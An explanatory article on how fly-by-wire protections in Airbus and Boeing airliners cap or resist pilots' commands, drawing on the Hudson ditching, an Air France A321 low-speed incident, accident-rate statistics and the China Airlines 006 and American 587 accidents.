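# When automation blocks the operator: human agency and decision quality in aviation

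## What it means for a machine to restrict its operator

Some automated systems can weaken, block or replace a command from the trained person operating them, and the best-known examples are in modern airliners. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese, lost nearly all thrust in both engines, and glided down onto the Hudson River in New York. In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the control stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The flight computers weakened that command, according to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010) of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The nose stayed about 3.5 degrees below the maximum that the same computers permit. All 155 people aboard survived, five of them with serious injuries.

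It isn't obvious that the captain should have had those extra degrees, because the software that withheld them also let the captain pull the stick fully back, close to the water and with no engines, without any risk of losing lift.

### Lift, stall and load

A wing makes lift by pushing air downward. How much it makes depends mostly on speed and on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air:

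L = ½ ρ V² S C

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area, and C a coefficient that grows almost in proportion to the angle of attack, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, C drops, and the wing stalls. This kind of stall can happen at any speed if the pilot pulls back hard enough on the controls, and it does not involve the engines stopping.

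An aircraft's angle of attack differs from the angle of its nose above the horizon by the slope of its path. Flight 1549 met the water at about 125 knots while sinking 13 feet per second, so its path sloped downward at between three and four degrees. Its angle of attack was 13 to 14 degrees, so its nose was only about 10 degrees above the horizon.

Pilots measure the load on an aircraft in g, the ratio of lift to weight. Steady level flight is 1 g. In a banked turn, the lift tilts with the wings, and only its vertical part holds the aircraft up. To stay level, the wing must produce lift equal to 1/cos φ times the weight, where φ is the angle of bank. The load is therefore 1.15 g at 30 degrees of bank and 2 g at 60. Because lift is proportional to the square of speed, the stalling speed rises with the square root of the load, and an aircraft in a level 60-degree turn stalls at a speed 41%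 higher than in straight flight. The aircraft's structure can also withstand only a limited load. Together, the limits on speed, attitude, load and angle of attack make up the flight envelope, the range within which the aircraft can fly safely.

The same arithmetic explains the captain's difficulty. An A320 normally approaches a runway at no less than about 1.23 times its stalling speed. At that speed, the wing can briefly produce lift equal to about 1.5 (1.23 squared) times the aircraft's weight. The pilot uses some of that extra lift in the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent just before touchdown. Flight 1549 flew most of its descent at or slightly below that speed, and was slower still at the end. A pilot who arrives slow has less extra lift available, and pulling back harder to compensate brings the wing closer to a stall.

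### A stick that sends requests

In older aircraft, cables or hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. The pilot moves the stick, the surface moves roughly in proportion, and the pilot corrects until the aircraft does what the pilot wants. The A320 instead uses a system called fly-by-wire to control pitch (nose up or down) and roll (banking). *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study of the accident, describes this system. The pilot's stick movement goes to a computer as a request for an outcome. The computer works out which surface movements would produce that outcome and sends electrical signals to the actuators that move the surfaces.

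The control law is the rule that converts stick movement into movement of the control surfaces, and because it is software, it can change in flight. At ordinary speeds, pulling back on an A320's stick commands a rate of rotation or a g-load. Near the stall, the same pull commands an angle of attack, and the software limits how large an angle a full pull can command. The stick feels the same throughout. As the NTSB noted, pilots get no tactile cue that speed or energy is running low.

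### Five things a machine can do with a command

A computer between the operator and the machinery can handle a command in several ways. Here, *u* is the operator's command and *v* is the command that reaches the machinery.

A warning leaves *v* equal to *u*. The A320 has a synthetic voice that calls "SPEED SPEED SPEED" every five seconds when the aircraft is running low on energy, and the pilot can ignore it. A warning helps only if the pilot receives it. On Flight 1549, the ground-proximity alarm went off 15 times between 300 feet and the water. The software ranks that alarm above the low-speed call, which never sounded.

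Resistance, or a soft limit, also leaves *v* equal to *u* but requires more effort from the operator, usually through a control that gets heavier as the system nears the limit. Boeing designed the 777 this way, so a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed the limit.

A cap lets *v* follow *u* up to a boundary and holds it there even if the operator commands more. Airbus chose this kind of hard limit for the A320's bank, load and angle of attack. When a pilot's command would exceed one of these limits, the computer "does not execute the command", as the FAA case study puts it. The boundary may not be where the pilot thinks it is. In some conditions, other software features weaken a nose-up command before the angle of attack reaches its maximum, as happened over the Hudson.

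In replacement, the machine sets *v* regardless of *u*. Some aircraft, for example, have a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward when it detects an approaching stall. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) pairs two examples from cars: anti-lock brakes, which pulse the brakes to preserve steering, and collision-avoidance brakes, which come on without any input from the driver. Only collision-avoidance brakes are a case of replacement, because anti-lock brakes modify a command that the driver gave.

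A machine can also act earlier, by removing options before the operator chooses, so that *u* can only come from a reduced action set. The machine doesn't have to resist or reject the excluded commands, because the operator can't issue them. Designers often do this to help the operator. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that decision aids reduce the number of responses a user must consider, to focus attention on the most workable ones. But the FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of its design standard, warns of trouble when none of the machine's options apply and the user can't choose anything else.

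### In the loop, but not in charge

A "human in the loop" is a person who must act or approve before a system's output takes effect. This arrangement does not guarantee human control, though discussions of automation often assume it does. The captain of Flight 1549 was flying by hand, and his final pull on the stick was necessary but not sufficient to determine what the aircraft did next. Authority is the power to determine what happens when operator and machine command different things, and the captain did not have it for the last few degrees of nose-up.

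A crew can fly for years without finding out whether the pilots or the automation have authority, because this only becomes clear when the two disagree. In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) lists conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot among the contributing causes.

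Newer terms for the human's role still leave the operator's authority unclear. An FAA plan for small passenger aircraft in cities distinguishes a human *within* the loop, who is always in direct control; a human *on* the loop, who supervises and can take over at will; and a human *over* the loop, whom the automation calls on when necessary. In *Enough Fluff*, a critique of such categories from inside the FAA, Kaliardos (2022) asks whether the person over the loop may intervene at will or must wait until the automation tells them how. The definition doesn't specify this, so it doesn't establish how much authority that person has. A supervisor on the loop may have complete authority over a machine that acts without prior approval, roughly the reverse of the captain's position.

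Authority is also distinct from the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome. An operator may have a working override but feel helpless because nobody explained it. An operator may also feel in control while a machine reduces their commands too smoothly for them to notice. This could have happened on Flight 1549, because the pilots did not know that the protection could weaken a nose-up command in those circumstances, and Airbus training at the time did not cover it. However, we can't tell from this what the captain felt in those seconds.

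### What the levels of automation leave out

The usual way to describe the division of labour between people and machines is a scale of levels. The best-known one goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the version that Cardosi and colleagues credit to them, it has ten steps, here from the lowest to the highest:

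1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lays out all the options.
3. It cuts them to a shortlist.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out an action if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a set time to stop the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then reports.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. It acts with no human involvement.

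Every step describes how far the machine's action depends on the person, including step 6, where the person can veto it. No step describes the reverse dependence, so the machine never has a veto over the person. Step 3 comes closest, but it leaves open whether the person may pick something that is not on the shortlist, so the shortlist could be either advice or a restriction.

The scale does not measure how much a system restricts the pilot. If one hand-flown airliner warns of a stall and another prevents it, the scale does not distinguish them, because the pilot does the choosing and the flying in both. An autopilot that flies an entire route but disengages as soon as the pilot moves the stick ranks high on the scale, even though it does not prevent the pilot from doing anything.

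In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale of automation with four classes of function, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. This describes a case like the A320 better. The aircraft's stall protection measures the angle of attack, compares it with a threshold, sets the largest angle available and moves the tail surfaces to match, so the machine does much of the work in all four classes while the pilot is nominally flying by hand. But an autopilot that the pilot can override would also score high in all four, so the scores don't show whether a machine restricts its operator.

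The scales treat control as a matter of degree, so they don't show whose command prevails at a limit. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the level of automation as the division of control between human and machine, which might seem to include final authority. But a machine that does almost nothing for hours can still have the power to overrule the operator for four seconds. The FAA design standard, which covers equipment such as air traffic control systems, lists the ten levels and deals with this power in a separate rule. Under that rule, which could apply at almost any of the ten levels, automation should not veto a user's action without leaving some means of override, unless there is too little time for the user to decide.

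Kaliardos's broader complaint is that a level of automation hides the functions underneath it. The car industry's standard has six levels. Kaliardos takes three driving tasks (speed, steering, and responding to hazards) and divides each by normal or backup mode, by assessing the conditions or performing the task, and by decision or action. That gives 24 combinations, before Kaliardos asks which of them belong to the driver. Regulators approving an aircraft review its functions individually, potentially hundreds of them, and don't use levels. Restrictions also need to be examined function by function, since one aircraft can cap the angle of attack its pilot can command, only warn about low energy, and leave the rudder to a mechanical linkage.

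### The same barrier for mistakes and exceptions

A stall-protection computer receives measurements such as stick position, airspeed and angle of attack, but not the pilot's reasons for moving the stick. A startled pilot who pulls the stick back at low speed can produce the same readings as a pilot who does so on purpose to soften a landing on water. A rule that uses only those readings has to treat both pilots the same way.

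So designers are choosing a policy for a whole class of situations. Suppose that a share *p* of all attempts to cross a limit are justified, that blocking a justified attempt does harm *B*, and that letting a mistaken one through does harm *M*. Blocking every attempt does less harm on average than allowing every attempt when

p × B < (1 − p) × M

A hard limit at the stall is easy to defend near the ground, because pilots almost never have a good reason to stall an airliner there and the mistake can destroy the aircraft. The Hudson case is harder to judge, because the software weakened the captain's nose-up command about 3.5 degrees short of the permitted maximum, in a region where pilots do sometimes have good reason to go. The further inside the real danger line a barrier sits, the larger *p* becomes. The NTSB did not take a firm position on either side. It found that the aircraft delivered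 the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time, but it also listed the weakening of nose-up commands among the things that make a good ditching hard to achieve. It recommended teaching pilots about the effect.

All this assumes that the danger is real. A false activation, in which the restriction comes on when the danger is absent, blocks people who were making no mistake and asking for no exception. False activations are hard to avoid when the danger is rare, as the FAA standard notes for alarms. In a hypothetical case where one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that catches 99% of the dangerous situations and misfires in only 0.1% of the safe ones would produce 99 correct activations and about 1,000 false ones in a million situations. False activations distract the operator and reduce trust if the detector triggers a warning, but they take control of the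 machine away from the operator if it triggers a cap or a replacement.

Designers can help the barrier distinguish more justified exceptions from mistakes in two ways. They can give the computer more information, such as height above the surface or whether both engines have failed, or they can provide an override that lets the operator signal that a command is deliberate. But extra inputs add things that can fail, and a pilot who is wrong is often as sure as one who is right, and will push through the same soft limit or press the same button. An override also takes time to use, and at the rate Flight 1549 was sinking when it touched the water, its last 50 feet would have taken about four seconds.

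## Hard limits: how Airbus aircraft cap the pilot's commands

The software that weakened the captain's last pull over the Hudson is part of normal law, the control law an A320 uses unless several things have failed at once. In normal law, the pilot commands the aircraft freely through most of the flight envelope, and the computers cap the commands near its edges.

### From stick to elevator

In a conventional aircraft, the effect of a given pull on the stick depends on speed, because faster air pushes harder on the same tail surface. In an A320, the stick commands a load factor, or number of g, that is proportional to stick deflection and independent of speed, according to the aircraft's operating manual, which pilots quote in the forum thread *A320 Flight Controls*.

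With the stick at neutral, the computers hold 1 g. A full pull with the flaps retracted requests 2.5 g, the most the software allows, so a half pull requests roughly 1.75 g. The computers keep the request within the limits and move the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down) until the load measured by the sensors matches it. They also trim the aircraft by adjusting the angle of the whole tailplane, which pilots of older aircraft do themselves. When the pilot lets go, the aircraft stays on its new path.

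Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. According to Albright (2015), a pilot's guide that draws on Airbus's training manual for the larger A330 and A340, the aircraft holds its bank angle if the pilot releases the stick when that angle is less than 33 degrees. If the bank is steeper, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees by itself.

### Where the limits lie

The load limits match the range that most airliner structures must withstand. They are 2.5 g to −1 g in normal flight, and 2 g to 0 g with the flaps and slats extended. These panels give the wing more lift at low speed.

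The bank limit is 67 degrees. A level turn at that angle loads the aircraft to about 2.5 g, so the bank limit is the load limit expressed as an angle. The computers slow the roll as the aircraft approaches 67 degrees.

Pitch can't go above 30 degrees nose-up (25 at low speed) or below 15 degrees nose-down. The computers start slowing the rotation 5 degrees before either limit to keep the nose from overshooting. According to Albright, Airbus's reason is that even the most extreme emergency does not call for a steeper attitude.

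High speed needs a different method, because an aircraft in a dive keeps accelerating even if the pilot stops pushing. Above the maximum operating speed, the computers add a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g to the pilot's command. They also reduce the pilot's ability to push the nose down, until at about 16 knots over the limit a forward push does nothing. A pilot who holds the stick fully forward will still go well over the operating limit, but will not reach the higher speed at which air loads could make the aircraft hard to control. This protection partly caps the pilot's commands and partly replaces them, since the computers raise the nose without any command from the pilot to do so.

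The rudder has no such protection in any of this.

### What changes near the stall

Airbus's angle-of-attack (alpha) limit has three thresholds: alpha prot, where the protection begins; alpha floor, where the engines respond; and alpha max, which the pilot cannot exceed.

Below alpha prot, the stick commands load. Above it, the stick commands an angle of attack:

α = α_prot + s × (α_max − α_prot)

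Here *s* is how far back the pilot holds the stick, from 0 at neutral to 1 at the stop. A half pull gives an angle halfway between the two thresholds, and a full pull gives alpha max. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to alpha prot and stays there. Without more thrust, the aircraft then gently descends. Automatic trimming stops at alpha prot, so the pilot has to keep pulling to hold the flight path. This need to keep pulling is one of the few physical cues that the law has changed. The computers also retract the speed brakes and reduce the bank limit to 45 degrees. FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, which documents a simulated version of the aircraft, gives the same bank figures.

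Alpha floor lies between the other two. When the angle of attack reaches it, the automatic throttle applies full go-around thrust, the power a crew would use to abandon a landing, regardless of where the pilot has set the thrust levers. This protection does not operate in every situation, and it needs working engines, which Flight 1549 did not have.

Alpha max depends on the flap setting, among other things, and was about 17 degrees on Flight 1549. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) describes how test pilots first find the angle at which the wing stalls, and engineers then set the three thresholds below it. Alpha max also falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At high altitude, the airflow over a large aircraft's wing starts to shake it well before the lift collapses, and test pilots take the limit of the flight domain to be the angle at which the shaking becomes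 bad enough to deter a crew. Airbus sets the cap lower still, where the shaking is only mild, according to its *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023). Airbus therefore chooses the margin between the cap and the danger, and pilots cruising at high altitude cannot reach some of the usable lift.

### A full pull at 150 knots

Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 150 knots with its flaps extended and an angle of attack of 11 degrees. Its alpha prot is 13 degrees and its alpha max is 17, angles it would reach in level flight at 140 and 125 knots. These figures are invented but plausible for an A320. The pilot sees a ridge ahead and pulls the stick straight back to the stop.

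1. At first the stick commands load, and a full pull with flaps extended requests 2 g. If lift kept growing in proportion to the angle, the wing would need about 25 degrees to produce 2 g at this speed. It would stall long before that.
2. The nose rises. As the angle of attack passes 13 degrees, the load is (150/140)², or about 1.15 g. The law changes, and the same full pull now commands 17 degrees.
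3. On the way to 17 degrees, the angle passes alpha floor, and the engines begin to accelerate to full thrust.
4. The angle stops at 17 degrees. Lift is proportional to the square of speed, so the load is (150/125)², or 1.44 g. The surplus of 0.44 g bends the flight path upward at about 14 feet per second, every second.
5. Drag and the climb use up speed until the engines catch up. At 135 knots the available load is down to 1.17 g, and at 125 knots it is 1 g. Below that, the wing cannot support the aircraft's weight, and the path bends downward even though the wing has not stalled.

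An aircraft that cannot stall can still sink. The pilot gets nearly all the lift the wing can produce at that moment, but that may not be enough to clear a ridge.

By the same calculation, with flaps retracted, the angle-of-attack cap takes effect first at any speed below about 1.58 times the alpha-max speed (1.58 is the square root of 2.5). The load cap reduces the lift available to the pilot only above that speed, where the wing could otherwise produce more than 2.5 g.

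### Normal, alternate and direct law

The limits depend on sensors, computers and hydraulic power. Airbus designed the protections of normal law to survive any single failure, but some combinations of failures disable some or all of them. The aircraft then switches to a control law that needs less information.

Alternate law follows certain double failures, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems. Direct law follows most triple failures, including the loss of all three sources of air data. The table shows what each law keeps, based on the training manual that Albright reproduces.

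| Limit | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Capped | Capped | None |
| Bank | Capped | Capped or none, depending on the failure | None |
| Pitch | Capped | None | None |
| High speed | Computers raise the nose | Warning only | Warning only |
| Angle of attack | Capped | Stall warning only | Stall warning only |

Alternate law is awkward for pilots because the aircraft handles in pitch much as it does in normal law, but a warning that sounds 3% above the stalling speed replaces the cap at the stall. Direct law feels different from normal law because the elevators move in proportion to the stick and the pilot has to trim by hand. The controls are also so powerful at high speed that, according to the manual, pilots should make small inputs. If all the flight computers fail, the crew can still steady the aircraft with the rudder and a hand-turned trim wheel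 while they try to restore one of the laws.

A crew can also take an Airbus out of normal law by switching off equipment that normal law depends on, although no single switch gives the pilot direct control, according to an Aviation Today article on the two manufacturers' designs. Three air data reference units turn raw measurements from probes on the fuselage into the airspeed and angle of attack that the flight computers use. In December 2014, after blocked probes on an A321 had triggered the angle-of-attack protection during a climb, European regulators issued an emergency directive, which the United States adopted in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015). *Airbus AD Revisited*, published by the trade publication AIN, explains that crews in that position need to turn off at least two of the three units. With only one left, the computers cannot check its data against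 another unit's, so they switch out of normal law, which removes the cap on the angle of attack.

This is an indirect override. The crew has to recognise that a protection is causing the problem, remember to disable some sensors, and then fly without the other protections that this removes.

### Airbus's case for the hard limit

Airbus's argument begins with how airline pilots, who have little experience of high loads, behave in an emergency. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Aviation Today that few pilots come near 2.5 g in training, and that a typical pilot could rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. According to the training manual, pilots who suddenly need a large load tend to pull hesitantly at first and then aggressively. When the ground is approaching, the aircraft loses height while the pilot hesitates, and pulling too hard afterwards can stall or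 overload it.

With a hard limit, pilots have no reason to hesitate, because they don't have to find the edge of the envelope by feel. Airbus tells crews who suddenly need the aircraft's best manoeuvrability to apply full back stick "as necessary, without any limitation". The load limit gives them the maximum g in the shortest time, and the angle-of-attack limit takes over as the speed falls. "You don't need engineering test pilot skills to fly this airplane," said Lauber, who claimed that crews using the system lose less altitude than they would by flying the manoeuvre themselves. According to Aviation Today, just 100 feet is the difference between survival and death in most collisions with terrain.

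On this view, the limit helps the pilot more than it restricts them. Without it, a pilot could in theory use all of the available angle of attack, but in practice will stop well short or go too far. I find no measurement in the article of how much height the average pilot saves, which would settle the matter.

Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, objected that structures have a 50% safety margin above 2.5 g, so an airliner should survive about 3.8 g. He also argued that hitting the ground does more damage than overloading the wing. His objection applies only at high speed. Near the stall, the wing cannot produce more g even if the software permits it, but in a high-speed descent towards a mountain, the cap withholds lift that might get the aircraft over it. Lauber conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

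The promise also has conditions. The operating manual, as the NTSB quotes it, guarantees that the aircraft will not exceed alpha max even if the pilot "gently" pulls the stick fully back. This is narrower than "without any limitation", though Airbus's flight tests do include abrupt manoeuvres. The aircraft may also stop short of alpha max, as it did over the Hudson. At Bilbao in 2001, the protection kept an A320's nose from rising when its crew tried to break off a landing.

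Most importantly, the advice holds only in normal law. Airbus adds that a crew who get any stall warning must immediately push forward to begin a stall recovery, because the aircraft may have changed to a law without protection. A pilot who has learned to pull without fear has to notice the change and push instead, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do in 2009.

### A loss of speed that both pilots missed

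In an incident near Paris, the protection worked without the crew knowing it was on. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, describes an Air France A321 descending towards Charles de Gaulle airport on 20 July 2012. The captain wanted to descend faster and pulled the thrust levers to idle. The engines were already idling, so this only disconnected the automatic throttle, which the copilot did not notice.

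The autopilot levelled off at 4,000 feet. With the engines idling, it could hold that altitude only by raising the nose, and the speed began to fall. A controller then reported another aircraft ahead, and both pilots looked outside for it. For 33 seconds, the aircraft flew below the 220 knots the captain had selected. At 177 knots, 26 knots below the lowest speed the crew could have selected, the autopilot disconnected and the angle-of-attack protection took over.

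Two seconds later the captain pushed the thrust levers forward while pulling back on the stick to stay at 4,000 feet. The pull lasted more than ten seconds and reached about three-quarters of the stick's travel. The engines took around eight seconds to approach steady thrust. Meanwhile, the wing at its capped angle could not support the aircraft's weight, so the A321 sank at about 1,000 feet per minute and slowed to 172 knots. It had lost 160 feet by the time it began to climb. The captain then pushed the stick forward for about three seconds to counter the nose-up effect of the thrust, and this push happened to switch the protection off. The aircraft landed normally.

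BEA credited the protection with keeping the aircraft inside its flight envelope and minimising height loss. The investigators did not work out what an unprotected A321 would have done, but a long pull at low speed with idling engines is a well-known way to stall. With the limit in place, the aircraft lost 160 feet, which was minor at 4,000 feet but would have been serious at 100.

The captain saw that the speed was low but never realised that the protection had triggered. No sound announces it. The "SPEED SPEED SPEED" call works only with the flaps well extended and below 2,000 feet, so it stayed silent. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, still indicated nose-up to regain 4,000 feet, although Airbus's procedure is to ease the stick forward and add thrust. For several seconds, the computers controlled the angle of attack while the captain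 believed the aircraft was simply slow.

BEA blamed the crew's coordination and their training, which had not covered a working autopilot with a disconnected throttle. Air France had warned its pilots about this combination five months earlier, after five reported events. BEA also asked European regulators to require systems that warn and protect crews at low speed in every phase of flight. There was no such alarm on this flight, so the hard limit served as the warning.

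### Accident rates by generation

Airbus relies on accident rates to show how much difference the limits make across a fleet, because one good outcome can't. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into generations. Generation 3, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and computerised navigation. Generation 4, from 1988, introduced fly-by-wire with envelope protection, and its jets made 59% of all flights in 2025. The rates below are averages over the ten years to 2025.

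| Accidents per million flights | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fatal, all causes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair, all causes | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Airbus puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents since 1958 at 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3, and attributes the reduction to envelope protection.

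The difference is probably not due to chance. Generation 4 aircraft have made 293 million flights since 1988, perhaps 150 million of them in the last ten years. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, a rough upper limit on its true rate is 3/*n*. Here that limit is 0.02 per million flights, still well below 0.06. But the ten-year window no longer includes Air France 447, and a generation 4 aircraft that is no longer in normal law can stall like any other aircraft.

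The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Newer aircraft have newer engines and displays, and the airlines that buy them may train their crews better. Airbus itself attributes a notable part of the fall in accident rates to regulation, training and safety culture. Runway excursions, when an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway, offer a rough check, because capping the angle of attack should do little to prevent them. Their fatal rate is also 60% lower in generation 4. If the same background improvements cut loss-of-control accidents by 60%, from 100 to 40, envelope protection would have to account for the remaining fall from 40 to 9, which is a large effect but smaller than 91%. This estimate is crude, partly because Airbus credits some of the improvement on runways to other new technology.

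Airbus does not count an accident as loss of control if a system failure was the main cause, so the figure could leave out a crash caused by a faulty protection system. The rate for all fatal accidents includes such crashes, and it is still about three times lower for generation 4. Both Airbus and Boeing leave out the Air India 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators have not yet settled the cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 rate by less than 0.01.

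Comparing individual types weakens the inference further. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 0.07 fatal hull losses per million departures for the original A320 family and 0.08 for the 737 models introduced in the late 1990s. Those 737s have conventional controls and no hard limits, but Airbus places them in generation 3, where their accident rate is averaged with that of much older designs such as the MD-80. This suggests that much of the gap between the generations comes from the oldest aircraft in generation 3. It doesn't show that the protections are useless, because the comparison covers accidents of every kind and the A320's record includes about a decade of earlier, generally more dangerous flying.

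The figures also do not separate the effect of hard limits from that of soft ones. Airbus aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025, but the category also includes Boeing's 777 and 787, whose pilots can override the limits. The 777 and 787 had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the ten-year period either.

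## Soft limits: resistance that a pilot can push through

Boeing's 777 also has flight computers between the pilot and the control surfaces. Boeing could have programmed them to block commands, but it chose resistance that the pilot can overcome. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), an account of the system by a Boeing engineer, calls a hard limit "envelope limiting" and a soft one "envelope protection". By these definitions, the 777 has only envelope protection.

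### What the pilot of a 777 feels

The 777 has a wheel, column and pedals much like those of the older 747-400. The 777's controls send electrical signals, so the aircraft has to create their feel artificially. Motors called backdrive actuators move the wheel and column while the autopilot is flying, so the pilots can see what it is doing. The same kind of actuator can also push against a pilot.

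In a steepening turn, this happens:

1. Up to a preset bank angle, the wheel feels normal.
2. Past that angle, the actuator pushes the wheel back towards level, and the pilot needs much more force to keep rolling. Warnings also sound and appear on the displays as the aircraft nears its limits, according to Aviation Today.
3. If the pilot relaxes, the wheel turns back and the aircraft rolls out of the steep bank. On the newer 787, this force brings the bank back within 30 degrees, according to the pilot-training website SmartCockpit.
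4. If the pilot pushes harder than the actuator, the aircraft keeps rolling.

An A320 also rolls back towards a moderate bank when its pilot lets go. The two designs differ mainly in how they respond when the pilot keeps commanding a steeper bank.

The 777's low-speed protection works through the trim. The computers hold a reference speed, and if the aircraft slows below it, they lower the nose to regain speed. A pilot who wants to stay level has to pull on the column. Normally the pilot can then relieve that force by using the trim switches to choose a lower reference speed. Near the stall this stops working, because the reference speed cannot be set below a fixed minimum. The computers also make the column much heavier to pull. The pilot can still stall the aircraft, but must hold that force by hand for as long as it stays slow. The same thing happens in reverse above the maximum operating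 speed.

The 777 also has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that disconnects the main flight computers. The pilot's control inputs then go to the actuators without any protection. This is a much more direct override than the Airbus method of switching off sensors.

### The case for leaving the last word to the pilot

Boeing argues that pilots need less retraining when an aircraft behaves like the ones they have already flown, and that a heavy control wheel gives them feedback they would not get from a silent limit. Bartley writes that the intent is to inform the pilot that a command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope while leaving the pilot able to give it.

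A soft limit also lets the pilot use the structure's 50% reserve above its limit load of 2.5 g, where Airbus sets its cap. According to Aviation Today, a 777 pilot can even exceed that reserve and go to 5 g "if that's what he believes it takes".

Ron Rogers, the A320 pilot who objected to Airbus's load cap, wanted something similar on the sidestick: a switch that would raise the cap to 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with two. Airbus's John Lauber replied that the extra half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a stall. That objection is weak if the switch raises only the load cap, since the angle-of-attack cap could stay in force. Lauber's stronger objection was that pilots would need training in when to press the switch, and that there were no data on which to base this training.

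### Flight 006 and the 5 g recovery

Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when it lost the use of its right outer engine. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right. According to Aviation Today, the autopilot countered with increasing left aileron until it reached the end of its range and disconnected. The aircraft rolled right past 60 degrees and fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet in two minutes. To recover, the crew pulled more than 5 g, which tore away much of the tailplane and elevators. They then landed at San Francisco.

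A 2.5 g cap would have halved the load available to them. How much that mattered depends on the height they needed to pull out. For a vertical dive at constant speed, the height lost in the pull-out is roughly

h = (V²/g) × ln(n/(n − 1))

where V is the true airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load in g. At 400 knots, this gives about 7,200 feet at 2.5 g and 3,200 feet at 5 g. On these assumptions, a capped aircraft would have levelled off around 5,000 feet instead of 9,000. The real difference was probably smaller, because 5 g was a peak and not a load the crew held throughout, although a gentler pull also gives the aircraft more time to gain speed. So a hard limit probably would not have prevented this recovery. It could well have been fatal if the dive had started 6,000 feet lower.

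The crew also went far beyond the structural reserve. The aircraft lost most of its elevators at 5 g and survived through luck as well as strength. Nobody could have assured the crew beforehand that the rest of the tail would hold.

Lauber answered that an Airbus would not have fallen in the first place, because an A340's low-speed protection would have disconnected the autopilot's altitude hold and traded height for speed before the situation became an upset. This is plausible, but Lauber inferred it from the design rather than from a test. An aircraft can also prevent this kind of upset without a hard limit. The 777 applies rudder automatically when the thrust of its two engines differs by more than about 10% of their rated thrust, and its wheel pushes back against a steep bank. The 747SP had neither hard limits nor the 777's soft ones, so its dive supports having some protection more than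 it supports choosing either kind.

### Flight 587 and the light pedals

Rogers gave severe wake turbulence as an example of when a pilot might need to override the computers. American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600 with very little restriction on its pilots' inputs, met such turbulence on 12 November 2001, just after leaving New York's Kennedy airport behind a Japan Air Lines jet. After the aircraft met the jet's wake for the second time, the first officer pressed the rudder pedals hard to one side and then the other, several times. This broke off the fin, and all 260 people aboard and five on the ground died.

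The A300-600 is an older design without the A320's fly-by-wire protections, but it has a hard limit on how far its rudder can move. A limiter let the rudder move 30 degrees at speeds up to 165 knots, 9.3 degrees at 250 knots and 3.5 degrees at 395 knots, according to the NTSB's *Previous Safety Recommendations Related to the Circumstances of the Flight 903 Accident* (2022), an extract from the accident report that the FAA republished. Within those limits, nothing restricted how often the pilot could reverse the rudder.

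Rudder reversals are dangerous because of sideslip, the angle at which an aircraft flies partly sideways. Holding the rudder to one side swings the nose and builds up sideslip, and the air then pushes on the fin in the direction opposite to the rudder's force. If the pilot reverses the rudder at that point, the two forces add up. The load on Flight 587's fin reached about twice the certified limit load, according to the NTSB's *Findings* (2022), while the usual safety margin covers only one and a half times that limit.

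The pedals gave the first officer little warning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) compares two common ways to restrict a rudder at high speed. A variable-ratio system keeps the full pedal travel but makes it produce less rudder, so the pilot's foot still has to move a long way. The A300-600 has a variable-stop system, which shortens the pedal travel too. Its pedal forces were also the lightest of any airliner the investigators evaluated. At high speed, a short, light press therefore took the rudder to its limit.

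The pilot could also overpower an automatic correction. The yaw damper, which makes small rudder movements to steady the aircraft, would have moved the rudder partway back towards neutral. But on the A300-600, a pilot who keeps pressing the pedal at its limit can suppress those movements, and the flight data were consistent with this. According to the NTSB, an unsuppressed yaw damper would have reduced the build-up of sideslip but not prevented it.

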